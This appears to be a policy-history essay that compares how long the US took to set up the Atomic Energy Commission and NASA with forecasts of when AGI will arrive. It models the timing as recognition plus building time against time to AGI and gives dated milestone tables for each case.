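# How long governments take to set up new national security institutions, and how that compares with AGI forecasts

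## What does it mean for a new institution to be ready?

Governments sometimes create new national security institutions after an event exposes a gap in the old ones. The United States set up the Atomic Energy Commission after the atomic bombings of 1945, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001. Each time, Congress had to pass a law, the president had to choose leaders for the new body, and the body had to get staff, money and buildings before it could do its job. How long this takes is now a practical question in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI).

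Private companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. If a government decided that AGI was a matter of national security, could it set up an institution able to direct AGI development before one of those companies succeeded?

Some people close to the field expect governments to set up their own AGI projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a part of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a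 nonprofit, also describe such a project as likely, though they consider it too dangerous to attempt. They write that the government might centralize all advanced AI development in the country, back one company, or choose a looser arrangement. None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how long the necessary organisation would take to build. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which drew on a year of work on the problem, setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

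### AGI and nationalization

An AGI forecast is of little use without its definition of AGI, because definitions differ and the differences can move the forecast by years. Kannegieter (2024), in a critique of Aschenbrenner's timeline, described AGI as technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. A forecaster who defines AGI as able to do most desk work will give an earlier date than one who requires it to cover every occupation, even if they agree on how fast the technology is advancing.

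Superintelligence usually refers to something beyond AGI. Barnett and Scher use the word for systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. The US government now uses it much more loosely. Eastern Eye reported in *Trump's AI power move* that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". An American agency with "Super Intelligence" in its title may therefore deal with ordinary AI.

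Nationalization means a government taking ownership or direct control of a private company or its operations. A government can have control without ownership. One contributor to *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to control AI companies, thought it plausible that Washington would hold significant power over security uses of AI, such as cyber operations and weapons development, while owning little or nothing of the companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum. Other points on the continuum differ in who holds the models, who may release them, who gets access and who makes the final decisions. By that account, the United States was not close to formal nationalization in 2026, although softer forms were already under way.

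A few writers do want full public ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for it more on grounds of public benefit than of security. Whatever the motive, somebody in government has to exercise the control, and the form of control affects how much the government has to build. A state that takes over a whole company gets a working organisation, while one that only wants a say over which models are released needs examiners, a procedure and the legal power to refuse, and it may have none of these when it decides to take on that role.

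### The timing argument as an inequality

The argument about timing compares three lengths of time, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. Let R be the time until the government recognises the stakes, B the time it then needs to build the institution, and A the time until somebody builds AGI. The institution is ready in time only if

R + B < A

or, which comes to the same thing, if B < A − R. Suppose that AGI is six years away and the government takes two years to recognise what is at stake. That leaves four years. A body that takes one year to build is ready with three years to spare, and a body that takes five years is a year late. If AGI is only three years away, the one-year body arrives at the same moment as AGI, which is already too late to direct its development.

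R is the hardest of the three to estimate. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner models it on the Covid pandemic. He recalls that almost nobody in authority took the threat seriously in late February and early March 2020, and that within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of GDP. He expects the response to AI to be similarly late and then dramatic. The comparison is fair for recognition but weaker for building, because the shutdowns and spending in spring 2020 ran largely through existing authorities, and Congress can appropriate money in days without anyone being hired.

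The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington towards much tighter control:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold, for instance in cyber operations, biology or autonomous research
- a major training run or jump in capability that regulators learn about too late
- military dependence on the most advanced models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

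Only some of these would have a clear starting date, as Sputnik did. Everyone might remember the date of a Chinese breakthrough, but military dependence would grow with each contract, so there would be no obvious day from which to measure how long a government took to set up an institution.

The first item on that list also points to a problem with treating R and A as separate quantities. If a government acts only once AI systems have become alarmingly capable, recognition will tend to come a roughly fixed time before AGI, whenever AGI arrives. A government that waits until AGI is 18 months away has 18 months to build its institution whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045, so a longer timeline helps only if somebody uses the early years.

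The government also has some control over A. A national project could shorten it by racing, and a halt could lengthen it. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development well before they need to use them. But an enforceable halt needs its own rule-makers, monitors and enforcers, so it would still take some time to set up. Barnett and Scher ask which of those tasks existing institutions could cover and which would require new ones.

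Recognition can also be partial. In June 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, over a suspected way around its safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and AI companies appear to have improvised the decision, and it remained unclear who had the authority to make it. Parts of the government clearly understood that something important was at stake, but that falls short of deciding to create a body that directs AGI development, and R in the inequality runs until that decision.

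B is the term that historical evidence can inform, because governments have built security institutions before and left dated records.

### Six milestones

Measuring B requires a defined start and end. Lead time is the time from the trigger to a stated milestone, and several milestones are possible. The table lists them with dates for an invented port security agency.

| Milestone | What it means | The invented agency | Months after the trigger |
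|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The public event from which the lead time runs | A cyberattack closes the country's main ports | 0 |
| Formal proposal | Someone with standing to start the process puts forward a definite plan | The president sends Congress a bill | 3 |
| Law or order | The legislature passes, or the executive signs, the text that creates the body | The president signs the act | 8 |
| Opening | The body takes legal charge of its staff, money and facilities | Staff from three older agencies transfer to the new one | 12 |
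| Working capacity | The body performs its main task under its own leadership, shown by a named result | The agency completes its first round of port inspections | 30 |
| Integration | Merged parts run on common management, personnel and financial systems | The three groups of staff share one payroll and one set of accounts | 60 |

The same agency can be called ready in one year if readiness means opening, or in five if it means integration. Counting from the signing of the act could give a figure of four months. The claim that new institutions take "multiple years" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the endpoint.

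Opening and working capacity are the easiest to confuse, because most new security bodies inherit an existing organisation with its own staff and facilities. A new body can therefore claim results in its first week that its predecessor achieved, so working capacity requires a result under the new leadership. Integration applies only after a merger, and a merged body can do useful work for years without reaching it.

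Real start dates can be just as hard to determine. The law firm Bracewell describes one example, the US Department of Justice's Super Intelligence Task Force, in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department established the task force in a memorandum of 13 October 2026 and announced it on 5 November. The task force also absorbs the work of an earlier one on AI, which the attorney general had announced on 9 January. Its start could be dated to any of these three days, which span almost ten months.

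For AGI, the milestone that matters most is working capacity, because the new body must be *able to direct the work*. The result that would demonstrate this capacity depends on the body's job. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes an oversight board of technical experts, with power from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, especially on training new models and expanding what a system may do. Congress's vote to grant that power would be the board's "law or order" milestone, and its first binding ruling on a training run would be a sensible test of working capacity. A project that develops AGI itself would have to pass a much harder test, perhaps training an advanced model under its own direction, which would require researchers, computing capacity and secure premises as well as a legal mandate.

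A coordinating group can start far sooner. On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, already hold senior posts elsewhere in government. According to Eastern Eye, the Force has 120 days to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which makes the report due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. If the report arrives on time, the Force will have completed its first main task in about four months. However, the Force will not function as an AI research laboratory, as Financial Express noted in *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Directing AGI development is a different task, so those four months are a poor guide to how long a body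 that does it would take to be ready.

### Why these three cases, and how far they can be trusted

The Atomic Energy Commission, NASA and the Department of Homeland Security are a reasonable set for measuring B because the US government founded each after a strategic shock. The shocks were public, so we can date them. Congress passed a law in every case, and a permanent body with real power over AGI would probably need one too. All three took over existing organisations. They opened within 12 to 18 months of the shock but took years longer to work as intended, so the measured value of B depends on which of those two points counts as ready.

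*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, an objection that would cover the comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission. But comparing lead times requires less similarity than most such analogies do. It assumes only that drafting, legislating, appointing and hiring take roughly as long as they used to, not that AI resembles a bomb. Even that assumption may be too optimistic, because the Commission took over plants and laboratories that the government already controlled, whereas the leading AI companies are privately owned. The Cairo Review lists compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional questions that a direct takeover would raise and that would be hard to settle quickly. The three older bodies faced few of these questions at their founding, so outright nationalization may well take longer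 than their lead times suggest.

Three cases are also a very small sample. If a future AGI body does open, and its lead time comes from the same distribution as the other three, each of the four is equally likely to be the slowest. The new body therefore has a one in four chance of taking longer than all of its predecessors, and three cases are not enough to estimate how much longer with any confidence.

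The more serious weakness is that all three bodies were eventually created, so the list leaves out proposed institutions that governments never set up. If ten shocks each led to a proposal for a new body, three of the bodies might open, after 12, 15 and 18 months, and the other seven might never open. The average lead time for the three would be 15 months, but only three of the ten proposed bodies would be open by month 18. We can use lead times from successful cases to estimate how long the process takes when it works, but we need to estimate the chance that it works separately.

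These cases may also overstate how long a new institution would take, because they were large permanent bodies, and a government in a hurry might settle for something smaller and faster. All of them are American, so they are weak evidence about China. According to The Cairo Review, China's government has so many ways to steer its AI companies that it has less need to seize them. The Commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI has not yet led to a new institution, and in mid-2026 the leading American AI companies were still privately owned and run. Nobody can say yet whether it eventually will.

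## How long did the Atomic Energy Commission take after 1945?

The Atomic Energy Commission opened on 1 January 1947, 513 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Enacting the law that established it took 360 of those days. The Commission carried out the first weapons tests it had planned itself about 32 months after Hiroshima, or 15 months after opening, which is one measure of when it reached working capacity.

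| Date | Event | Milestone | Days after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima | Trigger | 0 |
| 3 October 1945 | President Truman urges Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill | Formal proposal | 58 |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act | Law | 360 |
| 28 October 1946 | Truman names the five commissioners | | 448 |
| 13 November 1946 | The Commission holds its first meeting | | 464 |
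| 30 December 1946 | Truman names the general manager | | 511 |
| 1 January 1947 | The Army hands over its plants, staff and contracts | Opening | 513 |
| 9 April 1947 | The Senate confirms the commissioners | | 611 |
| April and May 1948 | The Sandstone weapons tests | Working capacity | about 980 |

The transfer took effect at midnight on 31 December 1946, so 1 January 1947 counts as the opening date. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Congress* (1947) gives both 26 and 28 October as the date the commissioners were appointed; the table uses 28 October.

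### A year of argument over control

The government had a bill ready almost at once. The Army's Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves, had built the bomb during the war, while an advisory group called the Interim Committee had drafted a peacetime atomic energy law. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Groves had Robert Oppenheimer brief the senior staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory on the War Department's proposal, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a wartime site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. President Truman backed the congressional version, the May-Johnson bill, on 3 October.

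The bill then met opposition from scientists. *The Manhattan Project*, a short official history, describes how Groves and two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told the House that the new commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Oppenheimer, with some misgivings, found the bill acceptable, as did the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, but many of the scientists at Oak Ridge and at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did not.

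Much of the objection concerned who would run the commission. The bill provided for a full-time administrator and a deputy. Civilians were meant to hold these posts, but the president could appoint military officers in some circumstances, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Opponents thought this could let the military take control, and they disliked how little the bill contained about peaceful uses.

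Senator Brien McMahon sponsored a rival bill in late 1945 that put civilians in charge, but it too ran into trouble. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), says the Senate hearings were losing momentum in early 1946 when two Republicans, Arthur Vandenberg and Eugene Millikin, stepped in, rewrote major sections and got the bill through the House-Senate conference. Vandenberg's amendment saved the bill with a compromise, a Military Liaison Committee through which the armed services could follow the Commission's work without running it.

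The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a full-time, five-member commission and a general manager, all chosen by the president. They would run four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians would advise on scientific and technical questions, and a Joint Committee of Congress would oversee the whole organization. The Act also made atomic energy a government monopoly and left it to the president to decide each year how much fissionable material and how many weapons to make.

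If Congress had passed the May-Johnson bill by the end of 1945, and the later steps had taken as long as they did, the Commission would have opened after about 300 days instead of 513. But the Commission needed the scientists who objected to that bill, and they were free to go back to their universities, so passing it might have left fewer people willing to work there. In 1947, Vandenberg still feared that rejecting the Commission's chairman would drive scientists out of the programme wholesale.

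### What the delay did to the laboratories

The Army kept the plants running while Congress argued. Groves and his deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, authorised modest short-term projects to keep the laboratories open, but the War Department was reluctant to use its wartime authority for much more than maintaining existing operations. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) records a steep fall in employment at the project's sites after the war, and many officials expected the hastily built plants to close.

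Los Alamos lost most of its well-known scientists in 1945. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer as director that autumn, gambled that the government would eventually want a permanent weapons laboratory. According to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory's first years, he told key staff at a meeting in October 1945 to keep stockpiling and developing weapons while they waited for a law. In November 1946 he sent the new Commission a full research plan. The plan went up the Army's chain of command to the chairman, but in Hewlett and Duncan's account there was in effect no one to receive it, because the physicist Robert Bacher, one of the commissioners, was the only person at headquarters who knew anything about weapons.

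In September 1945, a scientific panel listed the best opportunities for progress. Seventeen months later, in February 1947, Oppenheimer, by then chairman of the General Advisory Committee, found that nobody had since seriously explored new weapons, built a new reactor or organised a programme to develop one. Only the production of radioisotopes for research had met the panel's expectations.

The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, also had problems. Sustained operation in 1945 had made the graphite in the three reactors swell and distort the tubes that held the uranium. Early in 1946 the Army shut down the oldest reactor to keep it as a backup and ran the other two at reduced power, so plutonium output fell to a fraction of the wartime rate. The chemical process that extracted the plutonium also sent all the leftover uranium into waste tanks, when uranium ore was scarce.

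Congress did not cause all of these problems. Graphite swells under radiation no matter who owns the reactor, and many scientists left because they considered their war work finished. But the delay did prevent the government from responding to them. Chemists had already proposed a better separation process, but the Army hesitated to pay for research that was plainly for peacetime use. By the time the Commission could consider the process, its advisers ranked it second only to weapons among their priorities.

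One laboratory, Brookhaven National Laboratory, benefited from the gap. By the end of 1946, a group of scientists in the Northeast had chosen a site on Long Island, formed a corporation of nine universities and negotiated a contract with the Army. According to *Research*, a later chapter of the official history, these founders had made policy decisions that the Commission could never have reached in the chaos of 1947. The older laboratories could not simply copy Brookhaven, though, because it was a new project with no wartime duties to shed.

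### Seven weeks to take over

Truman named the commissioners 88 days after the signing. The Act barred them from holding other jobs, so they needed time to leave the ones they had, and they first met as a commission on 13 November. The chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power and development corporation. Bacher was the only scientist among the five.

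The secretary of war wanted to make the transfer as early as possible, but the commissioners wanted to see what they were taking over, and spent the first two weeks touring the main sites. They spent December on paperwork. They had to agree with the Treasury, the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office on how to pay everyone after the transfer, with the War Department on which officers would stay, and with the armed services on which work would remain military. They also needed a procedure for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to investigate the staff, as the Act required.

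Seven weeks is quick for an enterprise of this size. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission reported taking over more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, and more than 50,000 contractor employees. Hewlett and Duncan count fewer contractor employees, 38,000, and about 6,000 military and civilian government employees, spread across thirteen states.

The handover could be fast because very little changed below the top. General Electric ran Hanford, Carbide and Carbon Chemicals ran the gaseous-diffusion plant that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, all as contractors. Their workers kept the same employers after the handover on 1 January. The Commission made Nichols its acting deputy general manager and told everyone who transferred to carry on as they had under the Army. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, was 36, had been in the post for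 two days and had about a dozen staff of his own.

The Commission also had more freedom in hiring than most agencies. The Act let it set aside civil service rules "to the extent the Commission deems necessary". Wallace Sayre, a professor of public administration whom the Commission consulted, admitted that this wording pointed to exceptions rather than a separate personnel system, but after talking to the Commission's lawyers he concluded that a separate system would be legal. The commissioners liked the idea but put off formally adopting it because they expected Congress to object. Meanwhile, they used the exception to fill senior posts. The director of research accepted on 15 January, and the general counsel took office on 23 January.

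Some posts took longer to fill. The commissioners wanted an Army officer to direct military application, and negotiating his release from the Army took two months. Their first choice as director of security turned them down in late March. The acting security chief had expected FBI investigations to take four weeks, but they soon took six or more as thousands of forms arrived from the field.

Carrying on as before also caused problems. In March 1947 scientists at the Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge began an experiment with a critical mass of uranium 235. An Army order of August 1946, issued after a fatal accident at Los Alamos, required them to get approval first. Eugene Wigner, who led the scientists, thought the order had lapsed, but the Commission's field director thought it was still in force and stopped the work for two weeks. Nobody had yet reviewed the Army's rules to decide which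 ones the Commission wanted to keep.

### The confirmation fight

Truman had appointed the commissioners while the Senate was in recess, so they could take office before it voted on them. If he had lacked that power and the transfer had waited for the vote, the Commission would have opened on day 611 at the earliest. The commissioners spent their first three months in full legal charge of the programme without knowing whether the Senate would confirm them.

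Hearings ran from 27 January to 4 March 1947. Kenneth McKellar, an elderly Democrat from Tennessee, did most of the questioning, although he was not a member of the committee. Lilienthal had once blocked McKellar's attempts to hand out jobs at TVA. McKellar now tried to prove that Lilienthal had been at the centre of a communist cell there, a charge that a House committee had already rejected. He asked where Lilienthal's parents were born, and when he heard that the place was now in Czechoslovakia, he suggested that it was under Russian control.

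The Republicans, who had just won Congress for the first time since the early 1930s, objected for different reasons. Senator Robert Taft called Lilienthal a power-hungry bureaucrat who was soft on communism. Homer Ferguson of Michigan conceded that Lilienthal was not a communist but argued that he wanted experts to make decisions that belonged to the people. Others complained that he was shutting out Groves and the military, which reopened the argument over military control that the Act was supposed to have settled. One senator suggested returning atomic energy to the Army.

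In closed session, the committee's chairman, Bourke Hickenlooper, objected to the Commission's salaries. Its general counsel earned $14,000 a year, $4,000 more than the assistant attorney general. Hickenlooper also thought the Commission was using its hiring exemption so broadly that it undermined the civil service. He asked for the FBI reports on senior staff, some of whom had worked at TVA, and was disturbed to find vague charges of communist "associations" in them. That weekend the FBI sent Lilienthal a file on Oppenheimer, whose brother had been a communist. The commissioners were discussing it in private on 10 March while the committee voted.

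The committee approved Lilienthal by 8 votes to 1, with John Bricker of Ohio opposed. Bricker then moved in the full Senate to send all the nominations back to committee and have the FBI investigate every officer and employee of the Commission. In an informal count on the night of 2 April, his motion had a slight majority. Vandenberg spoke for Lilienthal the next day, and the motion failed by 52 votes to 38. The formal votes followed on 9 April.

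Hickenlooper, who supported the nominees and wanted a quick vote, told the Senate that the delay in confirming them had paralysed the Commission. The record is more mixed, because the Commission still acted on some urgent matters. In January a labour dispute threatened the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, where even a few hours' walkout might have done irreparable damage. The Commission appointed a panel of advisers on 3 January, had its report within a week and got both unions to sign interim terms by 17 January. In March it approved double shifts to build a plant that would make a critical bomb part.

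Other things did wait:

- Wilson postponed a meeting with the national heads of the two big union federations, despite continuing unrest at Oak Ridge.
- The independent personnel system stayed on paper.
- Policy on international control of atomic energy hung fire, according to the State Department, until the Commission could get down to business.
- The commissioners kept quiet in public about policy.
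- Truman did not approve the production programme for 1947 until 16 April.

By then a new directive for Los Alamos, a policy for the other laboratories and a plan for reactor development were all overdue.

The commissioners were still learning the subject, and most had not worked on the wartime programme, but they could rely in part on the General Advisory Committee, whose members all had. At the end of March the committee spent three days ranking the Commission's priorities: weapons first, then the new separation process, then new reactors at Hanford. Hewlett and Duncan judge that the committee's opinions were "almost overriding" that month because the Commission itself gave so little direction.

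### When could the Commission do its main job?

Lilienthal told the Senate in January 1947 that the Commission's main responsibility for the moment was to make atomic energy a weapon of war. It was still far from meeting that responsibility on 3 April, when the commissioners took a short report to the White House. For secrecy, the report left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal gave the figure aloud. The stockpile was very small, and Truman was visibly shocked. The next lines of the report were worse: "None of these bombs is assembled." The civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and the military teams meant to replace them had not finished training.

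This was twenty months after Hiroshima and three months after the Commission opened. That week, members of the General Advisory Committee flew to New Mexico and saw the other problems firsthand. At Sandia, near Albuquerque, technicians were sorting leftover wartime components in about a dozen run-down buildings. The Navy's plant for high-explosive parts could not expand its output before April 1948. The type of bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never been scientifically tested.

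The visitors recommended holding tests in the spring of 1948 for new designs that would get more out of the scarce uranium and plutonium. Bradbury had estimated that preparations would take nine months to a year. The tests, code-named Sandstone, took place on schedule in April and May 1948.

Sandstone is the best marker of the Commission's working capacity because the Commission chose the goal, set the priority and saw it through. An earlier date is hard to defend, because the uranium and plutonium production that continued without a break from the first day still relied on the Army's system. Even Sandstone was not entirely the Commission's own achievement, since some of the thinking dated from the Army's time. Bradbury's laboratory had already described nine new weapon schemes in January 1947.

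The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947), sent that July, describes a reorganisation still under way. The Commission wanted to replace the Army's centralised structure with five regional centres that could make their own decisions, and had set up two of them, New York in June and Santa Fe in July. It kept the Army's system of contractor operation, with more than 100 contractors, and ran none of its major programmes directly.

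Civilian research lagged well behind weapons. In March 1948, a month before Sandstone, the Oak Ridge laboratory had just changed contractors and had no director, and the Commission had not yet picked an architect for the new buildings it had promised. That spring Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois, wrote to Lilienthal to complain that the Commission was providing no leadership in research. Hewlett and Duncan partly defend the caution, since the research director had only $10 million for the fiscal year and hasty grants might have gone to weak projects. Still, the April 1948 date applies only to weapons, not to everything the Act required.

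The official history dates the full change even later. Hewlett and Duncan see a break in the summer of 1949, when a congressional investigation and the first Soviet atomic test began to end Lilienthal's era. In 1950 the Commission was still planning a large expansion of its plants. It is only at the end of 1952, more than seven years after Hiroshima, that they describe an arsenal, a rebuilt and much larger set of plants and laboratories, and a dozen experimental or research reactors.

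### Does it matter that the bomb already existed?

One objection to drawing lessons about AGI from this case is that the United States had already built the bomb before it set up the Commission. The Commission took over plants that worked, or had worked, along with the people who knew how to run them. An institution created to direct AGI development before AGI exists would inherit nothing comparable unless the government first took control of a company. On this view, 513 days is too optimistic an estimate for setting up such an institution.

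The existence of the bomb also slowed the creation of the commission. No other country had one until August 1949, and the Army could run the plants in the meantime, so Congress had time to argue for a year. A government that thought a rival was about to build AGI might legislate much faster. The two effects are opposed, and we cannot tell from one case which is larger.

The 360 days before the Act were spent largely on debating who should control a powerful technology, and a government could have that debate before or after the technology arrives. The seven-week handover is the figure least applicable to privately owned AI companies, because it depended on contractors who already ran the plants for the government.

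The Commission inherited less working capacity than one might expect. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945 but had none ready for use in April 1947. It still knew how to make them, but it had not kept the teams together or the reactors running, and the Commission spent much of its first year on repairs.

The Commission later directed the development of a weapon that did not yet exist, which is closer to what an AGI project would have to do. Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, and the first full thermonuclear device exploded 33 months later, in November 1952. The Commission was already an established organisation with its own staff, laboratories and money. Those 33 months are still a poor measure of how fast institutions work, because the designers at Los Alamos were stuck until new ideas emerged in early 1951, and better administration might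 not have produced those ideas any sooner.

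## How long did NASA take after Sputnik?

NASA opened on 1 October 1958, 362 days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. That was the shortest delay of the three main cases, about five months shorter than the Atomic Energy Commission's. NASA put its first astronaut into space 43 months after Sputnik and landed two men on the Moon after almost twelve years, so the date it reached working capacity depends heavily on which milestone is used.

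| Date | Event | Milestone | Days after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik | Trigger | 0 |
| 7 February 1958 | The secretary of defense creates the Advanced Research Projects Agency | | 126 |
| 5 March 1958 | President Eisenhower chooses a civilian space agency | | 152 |
| 2 April 1958 | Eisenhower sends Congress a bill | Formal proposal | 180 |
| 29 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the Space Act | Law | 298 |
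| 15 August 1958 | The Senate confirms NASA's two leaders | | 315 |
| 1 October 1958 | NASA takes over its predecessor's staff, money and laboratories | Opening | 362 |
| 31 December 1958 | The Army hands over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory | | 453 |
| 1 July 1960 | The Army hands over Wernher von Braun's rocket group | | 1,001 |
| 5 May 1961 | Alan Shepard becomes the first American in space | Working capacity, early date | 1,309 |
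| 20 July 1969 | Apollo 11 lands on the Moon | Working capacity, late date | 4,307 |

NASA's *First Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1959) dates the confirmation to 14 August, the day of the committee hearing. The table uses the date given in the later histories.

### Five months to choose an agency

In October 1957 the United States had several large rocket programmes but no national space programme. The Air Force was developing the Atlas, Titan and Thor missiles, the Army had the Jupiter and the Navy had the Polaris. Vanguard, the project to launch a scientific satellite, was a small Navy effort. *An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963* (Rosholt, 1966) describes its standing as "shoestring".

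Existing organisations responded fastest to Sputnik. On 8 November 1957 Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, told the Army to attempt two satellite launches. The Army launched Explorer I, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958, 119 days after Sputnik. Eisenhower had not yet decided who should run the space programme.

McElroy also temporarily put military space projects under a new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). He announced it in December and created it by order on 7 February, with Roy Johnson of General Electric as director. The Army, Navy and Air Force did the work as ARPA's contractors. Officials at first thought of it as a one-year agency, though it still exists as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Rosholt suspects that adding a fourth military organisation confused matters more than it helped. But ARPA kept projects moving, and by the end of March it had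 Eisenhower's approval for several lunar probes, six months before NASA opened and took them over.

Congress pressed for something permanent. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, held hearings on 20 days between late November and late January. Members then introduced several space bills, including one from Senator Clinton Anderson that would have given much of the programme to the Atomic Energy Commission. The administration opposed Anderson's bill and felt it had to offer an alternative. On 4 February, Eisenhower gave the job of preparing one to James Killian, his science adviser.

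Twenty-nine days later, Killian and two other advisers proposed building the new agency on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian body that had done aeronautical research since 1915. They acknowledged that NACA had little experience managing big development contracts, that its pay rules were rigid, and that it could not quickly stage the space demonstrations that national prestige might require. But it had a large technical staff, extensive facilities and a long record of working with the military. The advisers rejected a new Department of Science and Technology partly because it would take too long to get started.

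The timing inequality divides lead time into recognition (R) and building (B), and Eisenhower's approval on 5 March marks the end of the first and the start of the second. Recognition took 152 days from Sputnik's launch, and building took another 210 if we count until NASA opened.

### Why Congress took less than four months

The Bureau of the Budget led the drafting and had four weeks to produce a bill, because Eisenhower wanted it in Congress before the Easter recess. The drafters worked with NACA and Killian's office but did not consult the Defense Department until the end of March. NACA wanted a board at the top to shield researchers from politics, as its own 17-member committee had done. The Bureau wanted a single director who answered to the president. The Bureau prevailed, and the board was left with little more than an advisory role.

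Congress was ready for the bill. The Senate had set up a special space committee in February and the House had followed in March, each chaired by its majority leader. Hearings began on 15 April, and both houses passed the Space Act on 16 July. Eisenhower signed it 118 days after proposing it, whereas the Atomic Energy Act had taken 302 days from Truman's endorsement of the first bill to his signature.

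An argument over civilian and military control arose both times. Eisenhower's bill put civilians in charge of most space work, while many in Congress saw Sputnik mainly as a military threat. Congress left weapons and military operations with the Defense Department and created a liaison committee between the department and NASA. It also replaced the proposed advisory board with a council chaired by the president.

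The space bill had some political advantages over the atomic energy bill. Leaders of both parties wanted a law that summer, and prominent rocket scientists had asked for a civilian agency rather than organising against the government's plan. Congress also postponed some hard decisions. The Act left the president to settle borderline cases between NASA and the Defense Department, and gave him four years to move space work from other agencies to NASA. According to *Birth of NASA*, a chapter of NASA's history of Project Mercury, the Act did not specify who should run manned space flight. Congress could therefore pass the law without deciding who would get the most attractive projects, but some of the disputes it avoided broke out after NASA opened.

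### Sixty-four days from law to opening

Most people had expected Hugh Dryden, the director of NACA, to lead the new agency. On 1 August he told a House committee that he was unwilling to spend large sums on a crash programme with uncertain results, which annoyed members who wanted to overtake the Soviet Union. The press later reported that these members had vetoed him. Rosholt thinks it may have mattered more that Dryden was a nominal Democrat, since Eisenhower usually chose Republicans for senior posts. Several other people turned the job down.

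On 7 August Killian telephoned Keith Glennan, the president of the Case Institute of Technology and a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission. Eisenhower nominated Glennan to lead NASA the next day, with Dryden as his deputy, and the Senate confirmed both men a week later. The first atomic energy commissioners had waited 163 days between appointment and confirmation. Glennan divided his time between NASA and the institute until 9 September.

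NASA could open so soon after its leaders arrived because much of the planning was already done. When Eisenhower sent his bill to Congress on 2 April, he also told NACA to plan its own conversion and to work out with the Defense Department which projects should move. Within two weeks Dryden had set up a committee under Ira Abbott, one of his senior officials, to design the organisation, and it had draft charts by May. NACA and the Defense Department soon identified most of the projects to transfer, although no one could sign anything until the Act was law and NASA had a head. The preparations took six months, only two of which came after the Act was signed.

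The Act allowed 90 days for the changeover, and Glennan completed it in 64. NACA's staff became NASA employees on 1 October, and Rosholt calls NASA on that day "virtually identical" to NACA the day before. NASA inherited 7,966 people and five laboratories and field stations, which had originally cost about $350 million.

NASA also inherited about three quarters of its first-year funds, which Congress had originally voted for other organisations. About $72 million was left from NACA's appropriation of about $101 million for the fiscal year, and about $155 million came with projects from the Defense Department. Only $80 million came from a new appropriation for NASA itself.

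### What was missing on the first day

NASA attempted its first space launch less than two weeks after opening. The probe, Pioneer I, was meant to pass close to the Moon, but it climbed about 70,700 miles and fell back. The flight is weak evidence of NASA's own capacity, because ARPA had started the project and the Air Force carried out the launch on one of its own rockets.

NASA had no team of its own that could design and build large rockets, and no centre for space flight. Congress had authorised a centre near Beltsville, Maryland, but at the end of March 1959 construction had not begun and the centre had no director. Headquarters had 180 people when NASA opened, and Glennan did not approve its first official organisation chart until 29 January 1959.

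The new law made recruitment easier by letting Glennan fill 260 posts outside the normal civil service rules. Most of these posts could pay up to $19,000, compared with a civil service maximum of $17,500. He used this power sparingly at first, approving about a third of the appointments his managers recommended in October.

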